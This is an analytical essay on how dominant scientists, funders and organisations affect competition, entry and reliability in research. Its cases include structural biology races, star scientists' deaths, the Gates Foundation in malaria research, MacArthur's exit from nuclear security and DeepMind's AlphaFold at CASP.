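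The 21% figure applies to teams that had already finished. Teams that learned of a rival's result after collecting their data but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams beaten later. They used the time to add structures and write more about what the protein does, so some of the duplicated effort became new research. The data don't include people who never started because they expected to lose, the group that matters most for crowding out.

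### Haste

Fear of losing also affects how carefully scientists work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein ranked proteins by how much attention their structures were likely to attract, using only what scientists knew before they began, such as the protein's source organism and how many papers already discussed it. Teams working on proteins near the top of the ranking were over 60% more likely to be in a race than teams working on those near the bottom, and they finished about two and a half months sooner. Their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations worse on objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experiment could resolve.

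Adjusting for the size and complexity of proteins reduced the gap in quality by only about 10%, which suggests that the gap is not mainly due to promising proteins being harder to solve. The structural-genomics groups provide a better test, because their scientists cared less about publishing first but would still have found difficult proteins difficult. The quality of their work fell much less as proteins became more promising. Hill and Stein estimate that the quality of university scientists' work on the most promising proteins would have been more than half a standard deviation higher if they had worked as these groups did. The comparison is imperfect because the groups mostly chose smaller and less studied proteins.

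An experiment by Hill and Stein supports the same explanation. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some that a rival was almost certainly working on it. Those scientists planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who thought they were probably alone, and planned slightly fewer checks. Scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, also said they would hurry if they had a rival. In a simulation in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021), rewards for being first led scientists to use smaller samples and produce less reliable results.

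Scientists in structural biology later closed about 75% of the gap in quality by solving the same proteins again, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. It usually required a new experiment, because a structure can't be made more accurate without better data. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Even the low estimate is more than the total cost of the Protein Structure Initiative.

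This is the best evidence in favour of coordination. A dominant organisation that gives each protein to one team can let that team take its time. But the structural-genomics groups worked in separate centres, not a single organisation, and they differed from other groups in having a mission that didn't depend on being first. A funder could therefore get much of the benefit by changing what it rewards. Some journals already promise to consider a paper on its merits if a rival published shortly before, and in the simulation by Tiokhin and colleagues, larger rewards for coming second reduced the harm. Hill and Stein don't recommend less competition overall, because competition may also make scientists work harder and disclose their results sooner.

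### When repeating work is worthwhile

Some of the repeated work was useful. The top of Hill and Stein's range counts all 54,816 repeated structures as a cost of racing, but only about 20,000 of them improved on the original. The rest may have been waste, or may have confirmed that the original was right. Counting only the improved structures, at $120,000 each, gives a cost of about $2.5 billion.

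Whether a check is worth $120,000 depends on how often first results are wrong and how much an unnoticed error would cost. Suppose a misleading structure would waste $5 million of later drug research, and a repeat would always expose it. The repeat is then worth paying for if more than 2.4% of first results are misleading. A funder could reasonably pay to repeat only the few structures that many people will build on. Rival teams do roughly this without a plan, because they race for the most promising proteins, but they also rush the work.

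An organisation that removes duplication to save money also removes these accidental checks, so it would have to pay for deliberate ones. It may be reluctant to pay outsiders to look for errors in its work, and if everyone in the field has close ties to it, there may be few outsiders to ask.

Duplication is also useful before anyone knows whether a project is possible. The hardest part of solving a protein structure was often growing a usable crystal, which depended largely on luck. In Hill and Stein's model, several teams trying at once make it more likely that at least one succeeds. Once one team has its crystal, the rest of the work is fairly predictable, and a second team adds only pressure to hurry. Structural biologists used to have an informal rule that fitted this well: when a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, the others usually let it finish the work.

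The rule broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. It might be easier to keep in a small field, where everyone knows who is working on what, and a dominant funder could enforce it by refusing to pay for a second team. But a team that stalled would then hold up everyone else, so a funder that enforces the rule should set a time limit on each team's claim.

Having several funders doesn't guarantee a better spread of work. In *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* (2020), Madsen and Aagaard found that Denmark's public and private funders together gave a large share of their money to a small elite of researchers and a few topics. They thought this was partly because the funders had overlapping priorities and didn't coordinate.

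## Leading scientists, closed communities and the entry of outsiders

When funders concentrate their money on a small elite of researchers, as they do in Denmark, that elite may discourage other people from working on the same problems. The physicist Max Planck thought a new scientific truth triumphs only when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died while still doing research. These deaths make it possible to estimate what other people do once the incumbent has gone, which is evidence that arguments about crowding out usually lack.

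### How the study worked

Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 elite scientists, about 5% of academic life scientists. Each qualified through large grants, heavily cited papers, patents, membership of a national academy or early-career honours. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61. On average, these 452 had published 138 papers and received $16.6 million from the NIH.

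To find the subfields where a star was active, the study took every paper from the star's last five years that listed the star as last author, which in the life sciences usually means the head of the laboratory. It then collected papers on the same subject using the algorithm behind the "related articles" feature of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The algorithm compares keywords, titles and abstracts, but ignores citations and collaborations, which were among the things the study was designed to measure. One star was the biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003. A 1998 paper from his laboratory, on how budding yeast forms spores, makes up one subfield together with its 72 related papers.

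This gave 3,076 very narrow subfields, averaging 76 papers each by the year of the star's death. Half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star shared no papers.

Each subfield then needed a comparison group. The study matched the yeast paper with ten others from the same journal and year that had a similar number of authors and citations, and whose last author was a star of similar age who was still alive. One of the ten was about how hepatitis C behaves in the body. The study built a subfield around each of them in the same way, which gave 31,142 control subfields across all the stars.

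A star scientist's death makes a better natural experiment than retirement or a change of interests because most deaths have nothing to do with the state of the subfield. A scientist who chooses to leave may do so because the subfield has run out of good problems, and other people's reactions would then reflect that as well as the star's absence. The argument is weaker for the 229 stars who died after a long illness, since they had time to pick their successors, but the main results also held for the 185 who died suddenly. Before the deaths, publication had followed similar trends in the subfields that lost a star and the comparison subfields.

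### Who came in

A living star draws collaborators into a subfield and crowds out other scientists. After a star died, papers by collaborators, meaning anyone who had ever written a paper with the star, fell by 20.7% relative to the control subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, the same figure that Azoulay and colleagues had reported in a 2015 working paper. NIH grants fell by 23% for collaborators and rose by 12% for others.

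A star's death typically slowed a decline in publication, so the "rise" is relative to the control subfields. In the raw averages, publication in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then declined, but it declined more slowly in the subfields that had lost a star.

Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so a large percentage fall in their output could remove fewer papers than a small percentage rise in everyone else's output added. For every 100 papers, the subfield lost about two from collaborators and gained nearly eight from other scientists. Total output rose by an estimated 5.2%, although the margin of error includes zero. These counts exclude the star's own papers, so a subfield could still have ended up with fewer papers than if the star had lived.

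Neither effect was visible before the death, and both grew over time afterwards. After five years, the newcomers' gain fully offset the collaborators' loss.

The additional papers were mostly good, at least as judged by citations. The table groups non-collaborators' papers by how their citations compared with those of all biomedical papers from the same year.

| Long-run citations | Change after the star's death | 95% confidence interval |
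|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% | −9% to +4% |
| Second quarter | +1% | −5% to +8% |
| Third quarter | +3% | −3% to +10% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% | +6% to +21% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% | +15% to +39% |
| Top 1% | +38% | +17% to +61% |

The number of weak papers didn't also rise after the death, as it should have if the death had merely made it easier to publish in the subfield. This suggests that some of the people who had been staying away had very good ideas.

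The star's existing competitors might seem the likeliest to take over, but most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They weren't usually beginners, and had already made careers in other fields. (The study could identify authors only if they worked at US medical schools or had NIH grants, so it says little about newcomers from companies or from abroad.)

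These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on knowledge from outside it. Papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield increased by 14%, while papers that cited some did not increase. The newcomers also tended to use more recent research. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that they overturned accepted views in the subfield, but their measure, the disruption index, is too flawed to settle the question.

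### Why outsiders had stayed away

Very few of the stars had power over grants or journals that they could have used to keep rivals out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that assess grant applications, and another three edited journals. Leaving those six out hardly changed the results.

That rules out formal posts as the general explanation, but a leading scientist can also write a hostile anonymous review or speak privately to an editor. In at least one subfield, a leading scientist had a great deal of both formal and informal influence. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2023) describes the career of Piero Anversa, whose group claimed early this century that stem cells could regenerate damaged heart muscle. Anversa reviewed hundreds of papers for *Circulation Research*, more than anyone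 else in that period, and he and close collaborators sat on the editorial boards of leading heart journals and on NIH review panels. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce the results. Journals eventually retracted more than 30 papers, and Harvard forced Anversa out. The whole subject lost credibility, which also hurt scientists who had studied heart regeneration more carefully. The case involved misconduct, so it is a poor guide to how most leading scientists behave.

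To look for other barriers, Azoulay and colleagues split the subfields at the median of various characteristics and compared the rise in non-collaborators' papers in the two halves. If the star was the barrier, the rise should be larger after the death of a more eminent star. If the barrier outlived the star, as a close-knit group of associates might, the rise should be smaller where that barrier was stronger. The upper three rows of the table cover characteristics of the star. The lower six cover what the star left behind, and include only the more highly cited stars because little entry followed the deaths of the others.

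| Characteristic | Rise in subfields below the median | Rise in subfields above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Star's NIH funding | 1% | 18% |
| Star's citations | 4% | 13% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | 7% | 13% |
| Similarity of the subfield's papers to one another | 22% | 7% |
| Share of references to work within the subfield | 17% | 10% |
| Tendency of authors to form closed groups of co-authors | 14% | 7% |
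| Editorials written by the star's collaborators | 16% | 9% |
| Collaborators on NIH grant panels | 14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

Every row fits the prediction. The evidence is best for the first kind of barrier. Outsiders avoided subfields with a star scientist, even though the star seldom held a position with the power to keep them out. They may have expected little reward for challenging the star. Hill and Stein found that a little-known laboratory gets less credit than a famous one for the same achievement.

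The evidence on what the star left behind is more tentative. The differences for shared ideas and closed groups weren't statistically significant. The most striking result, for grant panels, depends on only 1,552 of the 16,890 subfields, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about 23% to a rise of about 11%. These are also correlations. The timing of a death may be close to random, but close-knit subfields aren't a random sample and may differ in other ways that put outsiders off. For example, a subfield where everyone uses the same difficult technique would look closed even if its members welcomed outsiders.

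### Whether the subfields had suffered

In their 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues came close to saying that these subfields would have done better without their stars, who "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long". They dropped that sentence from the published version and called the implications for social welfare ambiguous.

The more cautious version is right, because entry would also rise after a death if outsiders had been sensible to stay away before it. In the earlier model of entry, a newcomer with a 0.3 chance of solving a problem should stay out if the incumbent's chance is 0.8, and should enter if it is 0.4. Suppose the star's death reduces the incumbent group's chance from 0.8 to 0.4. The newcomer now enters, and anyone counting papers by outsiders sees a burst of new activity. But the chance that somebody solves the problem has fallen from 0.80 to 0.58,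 so the field was better off with the star, even though the outsiders chose sensibly in both periods.

Azoulay and colleagues found that the scientists who moved into the star's subfield didn't publish more in total or win more grants, so other subfields lost at least part of what the star's subfield gained. Whether that was a good exchange depends on the quality of the papers the newcomers would otherwise have written, which nobody knows.

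Some evidence suggests that subfields had been stagnating, since the largest increases came where the star's work had been losing momentum in the years before the death. But this compares the subfield after the death only with the end of the star's career, and the same star may have created the subfield twenty years earlier. The deaths of younger stars account for most of the effect, and the effect for stars who died at an advanced age was small and uncertain, so the study does not support the stereotype of the old professor who won't make way for the young.

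A gatekeeper may even help a subfield that is just starting, when researchers need to agree on assumptions and methods before they can build on each other's work. The prospect of controlling a field might also encourage scientists to take the risk of founding one. Azoulay and colleagues raise both possibilities, but they can't test either with their data, because every subfield they studied already had an established star.

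### Closed communities and results that don't hold up

If outsiders stay away, a leading scientist's results may also go without independent checks. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, checked 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular human gene. They compared the claims with data from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots measured the effects of thousands of compounds on gene activity in different kinds of cell. A claim counted as replicated if the measured effect was in the same direction.

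This is a lenient test, since a claim chosen at random would pass 50.3% of the time. Overall, 55.6% of the claims passed. Claims passed more often when the robots' results were consistent across experimental conditions and when several papers agreed, so the literature was still somewhat informative.

To study centralised communities, Danchev and colleagues used the 2,493 claims that were supported by more than one paper and had a consistent result from the robots. They measured centralisation by applying the *Gini coefficient*, a standard measure of inequality, to the number of papers each author had written on a claim. Suppose ten papers support a claim. If 30 different people wrote them, three to a paper, the coefficient is 0 because everyone has written one paper. If one scientist is an author of all ten, each time with two new colleagues, it is about 0.29.

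Claims from the most centralised communities had 64% lower odds of replicating than claims from the least centralised. If a claim from the least centralised community had an 80% chance of replicating, a claim from the most centralised would have a 59% chance. A claim supported by many papers from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

Pairs of published papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% of the time if they didn't. A reader who judged claims by the number of supporting papers would therefore have been most confident in those with the least independent support.

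The association is fairly robust. It remained when Danchev and colleagues removed the claims with ten or more findings, and when they removed the 796 claims from one pair of papers. At a reviewer's request, they changed their wording to make clear that they had found an association, not a cause.

Unreliable claims might cause centralisation as well as result from it. The blog post *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?* suggests that outside laboratories may prefer to follow up results that apply widely, so the more reliable claims would have more varied authors. Evans replied that outsiders can't know in advance which claims are right, and thought it more likely that laboratories withhold results that contradict their earlier ones. Danchev added that if outsiders were merely avoiding unreliable claims, the original group's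 papers should contradict each other, and they hardly ever do.

Neither reply deals with outsiders who try and fail. Suppose a claim is false, three outside laboratories test it and find nothing, and none of them publishes because negative results are hard to publish. The only papers on the claim will then be by the group that first made it, and the community will look centralised because the claim was false. Danchev accepted that laboratories probably leave many such failures unpublished. The direction of causation matters little to someone deciding whether to believe a result, since a claim that only one group has confirmed deserves less trust either way, but it matters a great deal to a funder that hopes to improve reliability by paying for more independent groups.

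A centralised community can also attract more attention than its results deserve. Kang and colleagues followed 28,504 biomedical subfields, taken from the study of star scientists' deaths, and looked for sudden collapses in how often other papers cited them. About 16% had one. A collapse was more likely when most citations came from people close to the authors in the scientific collaboration network. The odds were 74% higher in subfields where the distance between citing scientists and authors was one standard deviation below average than in those where it was one above. Collapses were also more likely in subfields where star scientists had written a larger share of the papers.

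Kang and colleagues infer that other scientists had tried and failed to extend the stars' results, but citations don't record failed attempts, and scientists may stop citing a subfield for many reasons, such as moving on to something better. The consequences for people in the subfield were clearer, as authors who arrived shortly before a collapse published less over the next five and ten years than those who had come earlier. More than 80% of the collapsed subfields still received new grants afterwards. Even so, Kang and colleagues don't recommend breaking up every close-knit group, since such groups may be crucial for starting risky projects that most people expect to fail.

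### From a scientist to an organisation

Most dominant organisations differ from a star scientist in ways that could make their effect on outsiders larger, smaller or even opposite.

An organisation's departure from a field is a much less useful natural experiment than a star scientist's sudden death, because somebody decides that the organisation should leave, often for reasons connected with the field's prospects. Organisations also outlive their leaders. After a star dies, the reputation that deterred outsiders begins to fade, though the associates who control money and journals remain. When an organisation's director leaves, its name, its money and most of its staff stay, so outsiders waiting for an opening may wait much longer. However, the director's colleagues still have an employer, so their output might not fall as much as that of a dead star's collaborators.

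The newcomers in the study also had advantages that people outside a small field often lack. US medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, many of whom could move to a neighbouring subject without much retraining. Most of them relied on NIH funding, which remained available after the star died. If a dominant funder leaves a small field, its money goes too, and entry could fall. The study is therefore a better guide to organisations that dominate through their results than to those that dominate as funders. Even for the first kind, the comparison is loose, because a subfield of 76 papers is tiny, while a large laboratory may lead dozens of neighbouring subfields at once, leaving fewer places for outsiders to come from.

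Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders rather than outsiders to take over where research depends on costly instruments, since insiders usually control access to them. They could check this only roughly, by looking at the tenth of subfields that relied most on clinical trials, which also need a large organisation. The effects there were about the same size as in the other subfields, but there were too few cases to be sure. They also leave open whether the results apply to industrial laboratories, where the market influences which problems people choose.

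An organisation can employ several leading scientists who disagree with one another, and it can pay outsiders to challenge its work. A star scientist rarely does either. If outsiders stay away mainly because they expect to lose, a dominant organisation can attract some of them cheaply by saying publicly that it wants competitors and by funding a few. This is less likely to work if outsiders stay away because the methods are hard to learn.

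The replication study is hard to apply to organisations for a different reason, which is that it measured shared authors and not shared employers. Two teams in the same institute with no authors in common would count as independent even if they used the same cells, protocol and statistician, while two universities whose scientists regularly write papers together would count as centralised. So an organisation can't show that its results are reliable by pointing to agreement among its own teams. It would have to check whether results confirmed only by those teams hold up as well as results confirmed by people it neither employs nor funds.

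## Malaria, nuclear security and protein structure prediction

Researchers can sometimes date a dominant organisation's arrival in a field or its departure, and so compare the years before and after. The Gates Foundation began spending heavily on malaria research around 2000, the MacArthur Foundation announced in 2021 that it would stop funding work on nuclear security, and Google DeepMind first entered the CASP contest in 2018. Researchers cannot average over hundreds of such organisations, as Azoulay and colleagues did with star scientists. Other things also changed in each field over the same years, so none of these comparisons can show cause and effect on its own.

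### The Gates Foundation and malaria

McNeil (2008) reported in the New York Times article *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* that the world spent as little as $84 million a year on malaria research in the late 1990s. Most of this came from the US military and health institutes and from European governments and foundations, since drug companies had largely abandoned the disease. The Gates Foundation gave the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine $40 million for malaria when the School considered $1 million to $2 million a large grant. Eleanor Riley, the project's co-director, told Walgate in *Bill Gates is opening windows on world health* that money for trials had always been spread over many institutions.

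McNeil put the foundation's spending on malaria research since 2000 at about $1.2 billion. Over eight years, that averages about $150 million a year, which is the figure to compare with $84 million. The sources disagree about what the two figures cover. Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* reports that the $1.2 billion also paid for fighting the disease in the field, so research may have received much less. The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008) gives $84 million as the average for the 1990s, while McNeil gives it as a low point late in the decade.

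The foundation's share also depends on what everyone else was spending by 2008, which neither figure includes. The table gives its share under different assumptions about both.

| Foundation's spending on research | Others still spend $84m a year | Others now spend $168m a year |
|---|---|---|
| $150m a year (all of its malaria money) | 64% | 47% |
| $75m a year (half of it) | 47% | 31% |

The foundation is a very large funder in every case, but it supplies most of the money in only one. If it did spend $150 million a year on research, total research funding must have risen, because that alone is well above $84 million. These figures can't show whether other funders gave less than they would have without the foundation.

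In late 2007 Arata Kochi, the malaria chief of the World Health Organization (WHO), complained about the effects of this money in a memo to the agency's director general. Kochi accepted that the money was crucial. But he wrote that many leading malaria scientists were now "locked up in a 'cartel'", each with funding linked to that of others in the group. Because they all had an interest in protecting one another's work, it was becoming hard to get independent reviews of research proposals. (Critics of biosecurity funding have made a similar complaint.)

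This problem grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose a field has twenty people who know enough to review a proposal, and ten have linked grants. If a funder picks three reviewers at random, there is an 11% chance that none has a linked grant. If fifteen have linked grants, the chance is below 1%. The funder can still seek out the other five, but those five would have to review every proposal.

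Kochi also thought the foundation was pressing the WHO to adopt the results of foundation-funded research. His example was IPTi, which gives babies an old malaria drug, Fansidar, at three of their vaccination visits. Early studies found that it reduced malaria cases by about 25%. But each dose protected a baby for only a month, resistance to the drug was growing, and the drug caused rare deadly reactions. According to Kochi, the foundation and the scientists it backed responded to the WHO's objections with "intense and aggressive opposition".

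Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, replied that it did not hold scientists captive and encouraged a lot of external review. A WHO spokeswoman said the memo gave one department's view, and that the committees that set the agency's policies included scientists without Gates money. Some grantees later defended the foundation in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, a letter to the Lancet. They were answering David McCoy and colleagues, who had concluded that the foundation gave out money through personal networks, with no independent peer review. The grantees said their own proposals had gone through rigorous review. They added that six of their programmes, which McCoy and colleagues had classified under European or American institutions, passed most of the money to developing countries.

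These replies only partly answer Kochi. A foundation can send every proposal to outside experts and still get lenient reviews if those experts belong to the same partnerships as the applicants. The grantees' own independence was also in question, so their assurance that the reviews were rigorous is weaker evidence than their claim about where the money went, which the programmes' accounts could confirm.

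There are other explanations for what Kochi saw. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, agreed that there was "group think" but blamed the foundation's malaria chief, Regina Rabinovich, whom he called autocratic. Yamada called this description inaccurate. If Attaran was right, a change of staff could have solved the problem without changing the foundation's share. The WHO also had its own reasons to resent the foundation, which had given $105 million for a new institute at the University of Washington to do work that had been central to the WHO. The Center for Global Development's *Arata Kochi* (2006), published about eighteen months before the memo, described malaria as a divisive field and credited Kochi with seeing the need for more consensus, so six years of Gates money had evidently not ended all disagreement.

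The foundation did influence which problems malaria researchers worked on. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria. The foundation then heavily emphasised a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease but wouldn't protect the recipient, according to KFF's *How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*, a summary of a Seattle Times report. Very few experts expected malaria to disappear within a few decades, and Kochi thought the money would do more good if spent on mosquito nets, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008) reported.

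Whether this counts as agenda narrowing depends on what happened to other malaria research. Suppose total funding rose from $84 million to $234 million a year and half of it went to eradication. Other research would then have $117 million a year, 39% more than the whole field had before, even though its share had halved. Kochi gave an example of pressure on policy, but to show that variety had fallen he would have needed to count the projects or approaches that researchers had dropped.

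### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

If a dominant funder has been displacing other donors' money, as in the neutrality model, some of that money should return when the funder leaves.

The MacArthur Foundation began funding work on international security in 1984, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Its nuclear grants went to think tanks, university centres and campaign groups. The foundation's own *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* credits these grantees with many of the ideas behind the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, which led to the dismantling of thousands of nuclear weapons. The foundation is not a neutral judge of its legacy, but the example shows the kind of work its grants were meant to support.

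Toma (2022) calculated in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* that philanthropists spent about $47 million a year on nuclear issues between 2014 and 2020, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million, or 32%. MacArthur estimated its share at around 45%, perhaps because it counted only money for civil-society groups. Both figures are below Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety grants. But Toma, who had worked for an association of peace and security funders, called MacArthur a "keystone" because several of its grantees had few other major funders. Some grantees relied on MacArthur for a major part of their annual budgets, according to Politico (2021).

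MacArthur reviewed the programme in late 2020 and announced in early 2021 that it would leave. It made about $30 million in final grants before the programme ended in 2024. If its review found that further grants would achieve little, other funders may have stayed away because they had reached the same conclusion.

Toma expected Longview Philanthropy to replace most of the lost money. It planned to give about $10 million a year to nuclear security, which would leave a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023. This estimate treats all of Longview's money as a replacement for MacArthur's. But Longview had been in touch with the other nuclear funders for several years and might have started its programme even if MacArthur had stayed. In that case, MacArthur's exit cost the field the full $15 million a year, three times the estimated gap. Toma also predicted a massive and possibly irreversible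 loss of experts, while arguing that new funders should enter the field.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), for which evaluators interviewed 68 people, concluded that the field would have far fewer resources. Ten organisations that MacArthur considered essential to the field had received $12.8 million in flexible grants, partly to give them time to look for other funders. All ten tried, and nearly half found some replacement money. The evaluators counted any amount, so even the organisations that found money may have replaced only a fraction of the MacArthur funding they were losing. Most of the ten worried that they couldn't carry on as before.

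MacArthur was also closing other large programmes around this time. In early 2024, its grantees told Inside Philanthropy that nuclear security was having the most trouble because it had so few funders to begin with (*MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*).

All this is evidence against large-scale displacement. The field ended up with less money even though Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made nuclear war seem more likely, which gave other funders another reason to give more. However, a foundation can take years to set up a new programme, and the evaluators finished their interviews in July 2024, so some money may have come later.

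The case also shows that the replacement test can be too optimistic, because it measures whether other funders could step in, not whether they will. MacArthur should have been easy to replace, since the other nuclear funders gave about $32 million a year and could have covered half of its grants with $7.5 million, less than a quarter of their budgets. Yet more than half of the ten essential organisations had found no replacement money by the time of the evaluation. The other funders had grantees of their own and no obligation to take on MacArthur's.

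MacArthur's departure doesn't seem to have made room for newcomers either, and much of the money that could have supported them left with it. The evaluators noted that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers had struggled to establish themselves, much as in a subfield with a star scientist. MacArthur spent $5.5 million of its final grants on bringing in new people and organisations, but a few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

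It is hard to tell whether the field's output has fallen. The evaluators thought the field's main strength was producing reports, articles and events, but they finished too early to measure any decline. Changes in nuclear policy can't be used as a measure instead, because the US government spends more than a thousand times as much on nuclear weapons and related work as philanthropists spend trying to reduce the danger.

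MacArthur's exit could do some good. Toma thought that a funder sometimes kept a group on "philanthropic life-support" for years, as its only donor but giving too little for it to achieve much, and that some groups should merge or close. The exit may force them to decide, but it puts the same pressure on excellent groups with few other donors.

### DeepMind's arrival at CASP

Before 2018, dozens of academic groups worked on protein structure prediction and made slow progress. The CASP competition scores each prediction from 0 to 100, based on roughly how much of the protein is in the right place, and treats a score of 90 as comparable to an experimental result. Up to 2016, the winning team's average rarely exceeded 40, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). DeepMind's first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in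 2020.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, an academic who competed in 2018 with his own method, wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that most of the other competitors felt "existential angst". He had never found the largest academic groups intimidating, because he thought his ideas were ahead of theirs, but he was no longer sure that working on structure prediction made sense for his career. Nearly everyone he spoke to had the same worry. He expected some to join industrial laboratories and others to choose problems where they would not compete directly with DeepMind.

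Two years later, after AlphaFold2 had produced the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, AlQuraishi (2020) warned more bluntly in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that DeepMind's dominance "should make any prospective researcher take pause before entering the field".

AlQuraishi also thought that academics were partly to blame for losing to DeepMind, whose team of about ten had beaten a field of perhaps a few hundred. Academic groups kept their discoveries secret until each round of CASP, so they learned from one another only once every two years. By 2018 Jinbo Xu's group had a better way of predicting the distances between parts of a protein, and Yang Zhang's had better software for turning such predictions into a structure. AlQuraishi thought that combining the two might have rivalled the first AlphaFold. Zollman's case for a little isolation leaves out cases like this, where two groups each have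 half of a solution.

AlphaFold is good evidence that a concentrated team can do better than a dispersed field, but DeepMind differed from academic laboratories in more than size and secrecy. It also had far more computing power, and it employed professional engineers, who are almost absent from academic laboratories. AlQuraishi attributed about half of the first AlphaFold's improvement to engineering and half to fairly simple ideas.

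AlQuraishi also saw a cost. If the work had taken ten years, several laboratories would have published ideas during that time, and some might have been useful for other problems. Once a problem has a solution, it becomes hard to publish a different one, so promising alternatives may never develop. He still preferred having AlphaFold2 to having the alternatives.

### Who stayed, and what they worked on

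Academics kept taking part in CASP. About 100 groups participated in 2018, according to the NIH grant record. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports 110 groups from 22 countries in 2024. More than 100 research centres took part in 2026.

A related contest called CAPRI, which tests predictions of how proteins bind to one another, did lose participants. *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction in the Pre‐ and Post‐AlphaFold Era* counts 45 groups of human predictors and scorers in the rounds before AlphaFold2 and 32 in the rounds after it, although the number of models submitted rose from 8,535 to 10,007. The comparison is rough because a group is counted in a period if it took part in any round, and one period may have offered more chances to join than the other.

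The number of groups also doesn't measure how varied their work is. Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, found that no group stood out in 2022, but most of the best ones used AlphaFold2 in some way. By 2024, the large majority of methods used a version of AlphaFold.

The questions, however, became more varied. After AlphaFold2's success with single proteins, CASP dropped three categories, including the refinement of rough models. *New prediction categories in CASP15* lists four new ones, among them RNA structure, how small molecules bind to proteins, and proteins that switch between several shapes. CASP's organisers chose these after surveying participants, so DeepMind influenced the agenda mainly by making some of the old categories obsolete.

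Older methods proved useful for some of the new questions. In 2024 deep learning was still no better than traditional methods at predicting RNA structures. To predict the structures of antibodies bound to their targets, one of the most successful groups combined several versions of AlphaFold with a traditional physics-based method. If every group had switched entirely to AlphaFold in 2021, nobody would have been ready to try that combination.

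DeepMind's success also brought computer scientists into biology. Laboratories run by life scientists hired more computer scientists after the first AlphaFold appeared, according to Hill and Stein's summary of work by Cavalli, in *Responding to Advances in AI*. Experimental biologists also worked with computer scientists more often after AlphaFold2. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) found that this effect shrank between 2022 and 2024, probably because the tools had become easy enough for biologists to use alone.

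Some of the progress would have happened without DeepMind. The second-best group in 2018 had improved about as much as recent trends predicted, without help from AlphaFold. But AlQuraishi hadn't expected AlphaFold2's level of accuracy until the late 2020s. If he was right, DeepMind brought it forward by most of a decade. DeepMind could do this partly because AlphaFold2 learned from structures in the public Protein Data Bank, including those from the publicly funded structural-genomics groups.

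### Effects on experimental biology

DeepMind's tools were not open at first. AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's 2020 presentation contained almost no detail, and David Baker's group built an open program, RoseTTAFold, which was the best one available to other scientists for a month. In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code and predictions for 365,000 proteins. A year later it had published predictions for more than 200 million.

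Scientists who determine structures by experiment now had a free alternative to their work. AlQuraishi had predicted that demand for crystallography would fall, though only after three to five years or more. Hill and Stein found that the number of new experimental structures had hardly changed by early 2024. That is too soon to prove AlQuraishi wrong, and Hill and Stein suggest that some experimenters, many of whom have permanent jobs, may prefer to keep doing what they were trained to do.

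But many experimenters had begun to use AlphaFold. An X-ray experiment records only part of the information needed to work out a protein's structure, and scientists usually fill the gap by starting from the known structure of a similar protein. For a protein with no known relatives, they can now start from AlphaFold's prediction. The share of structures of such proteins solved using a template rose by 21 percentage points, and by the end of the study more than half of these structures relied on AlphaFold templates, according to the NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*.

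AlphaFold also affected research on what proteins do. Before its release, only 8% of the half-million proteins in Hill and Stein's main database had an experimental structure. Basic research on the other proteins then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on that 8%. Early drug research did not shift in the same way, though much of what companies do is never published.

The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) linked AlphaFold, directly or indirectly, to 550,000 publications and almost 2 million researchers. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the same analysis found that researchers who use AlphaFold2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. Those researchers may already have been submitting more, because the most productive structural biologists were also the most likely to adopt AlphaFold.

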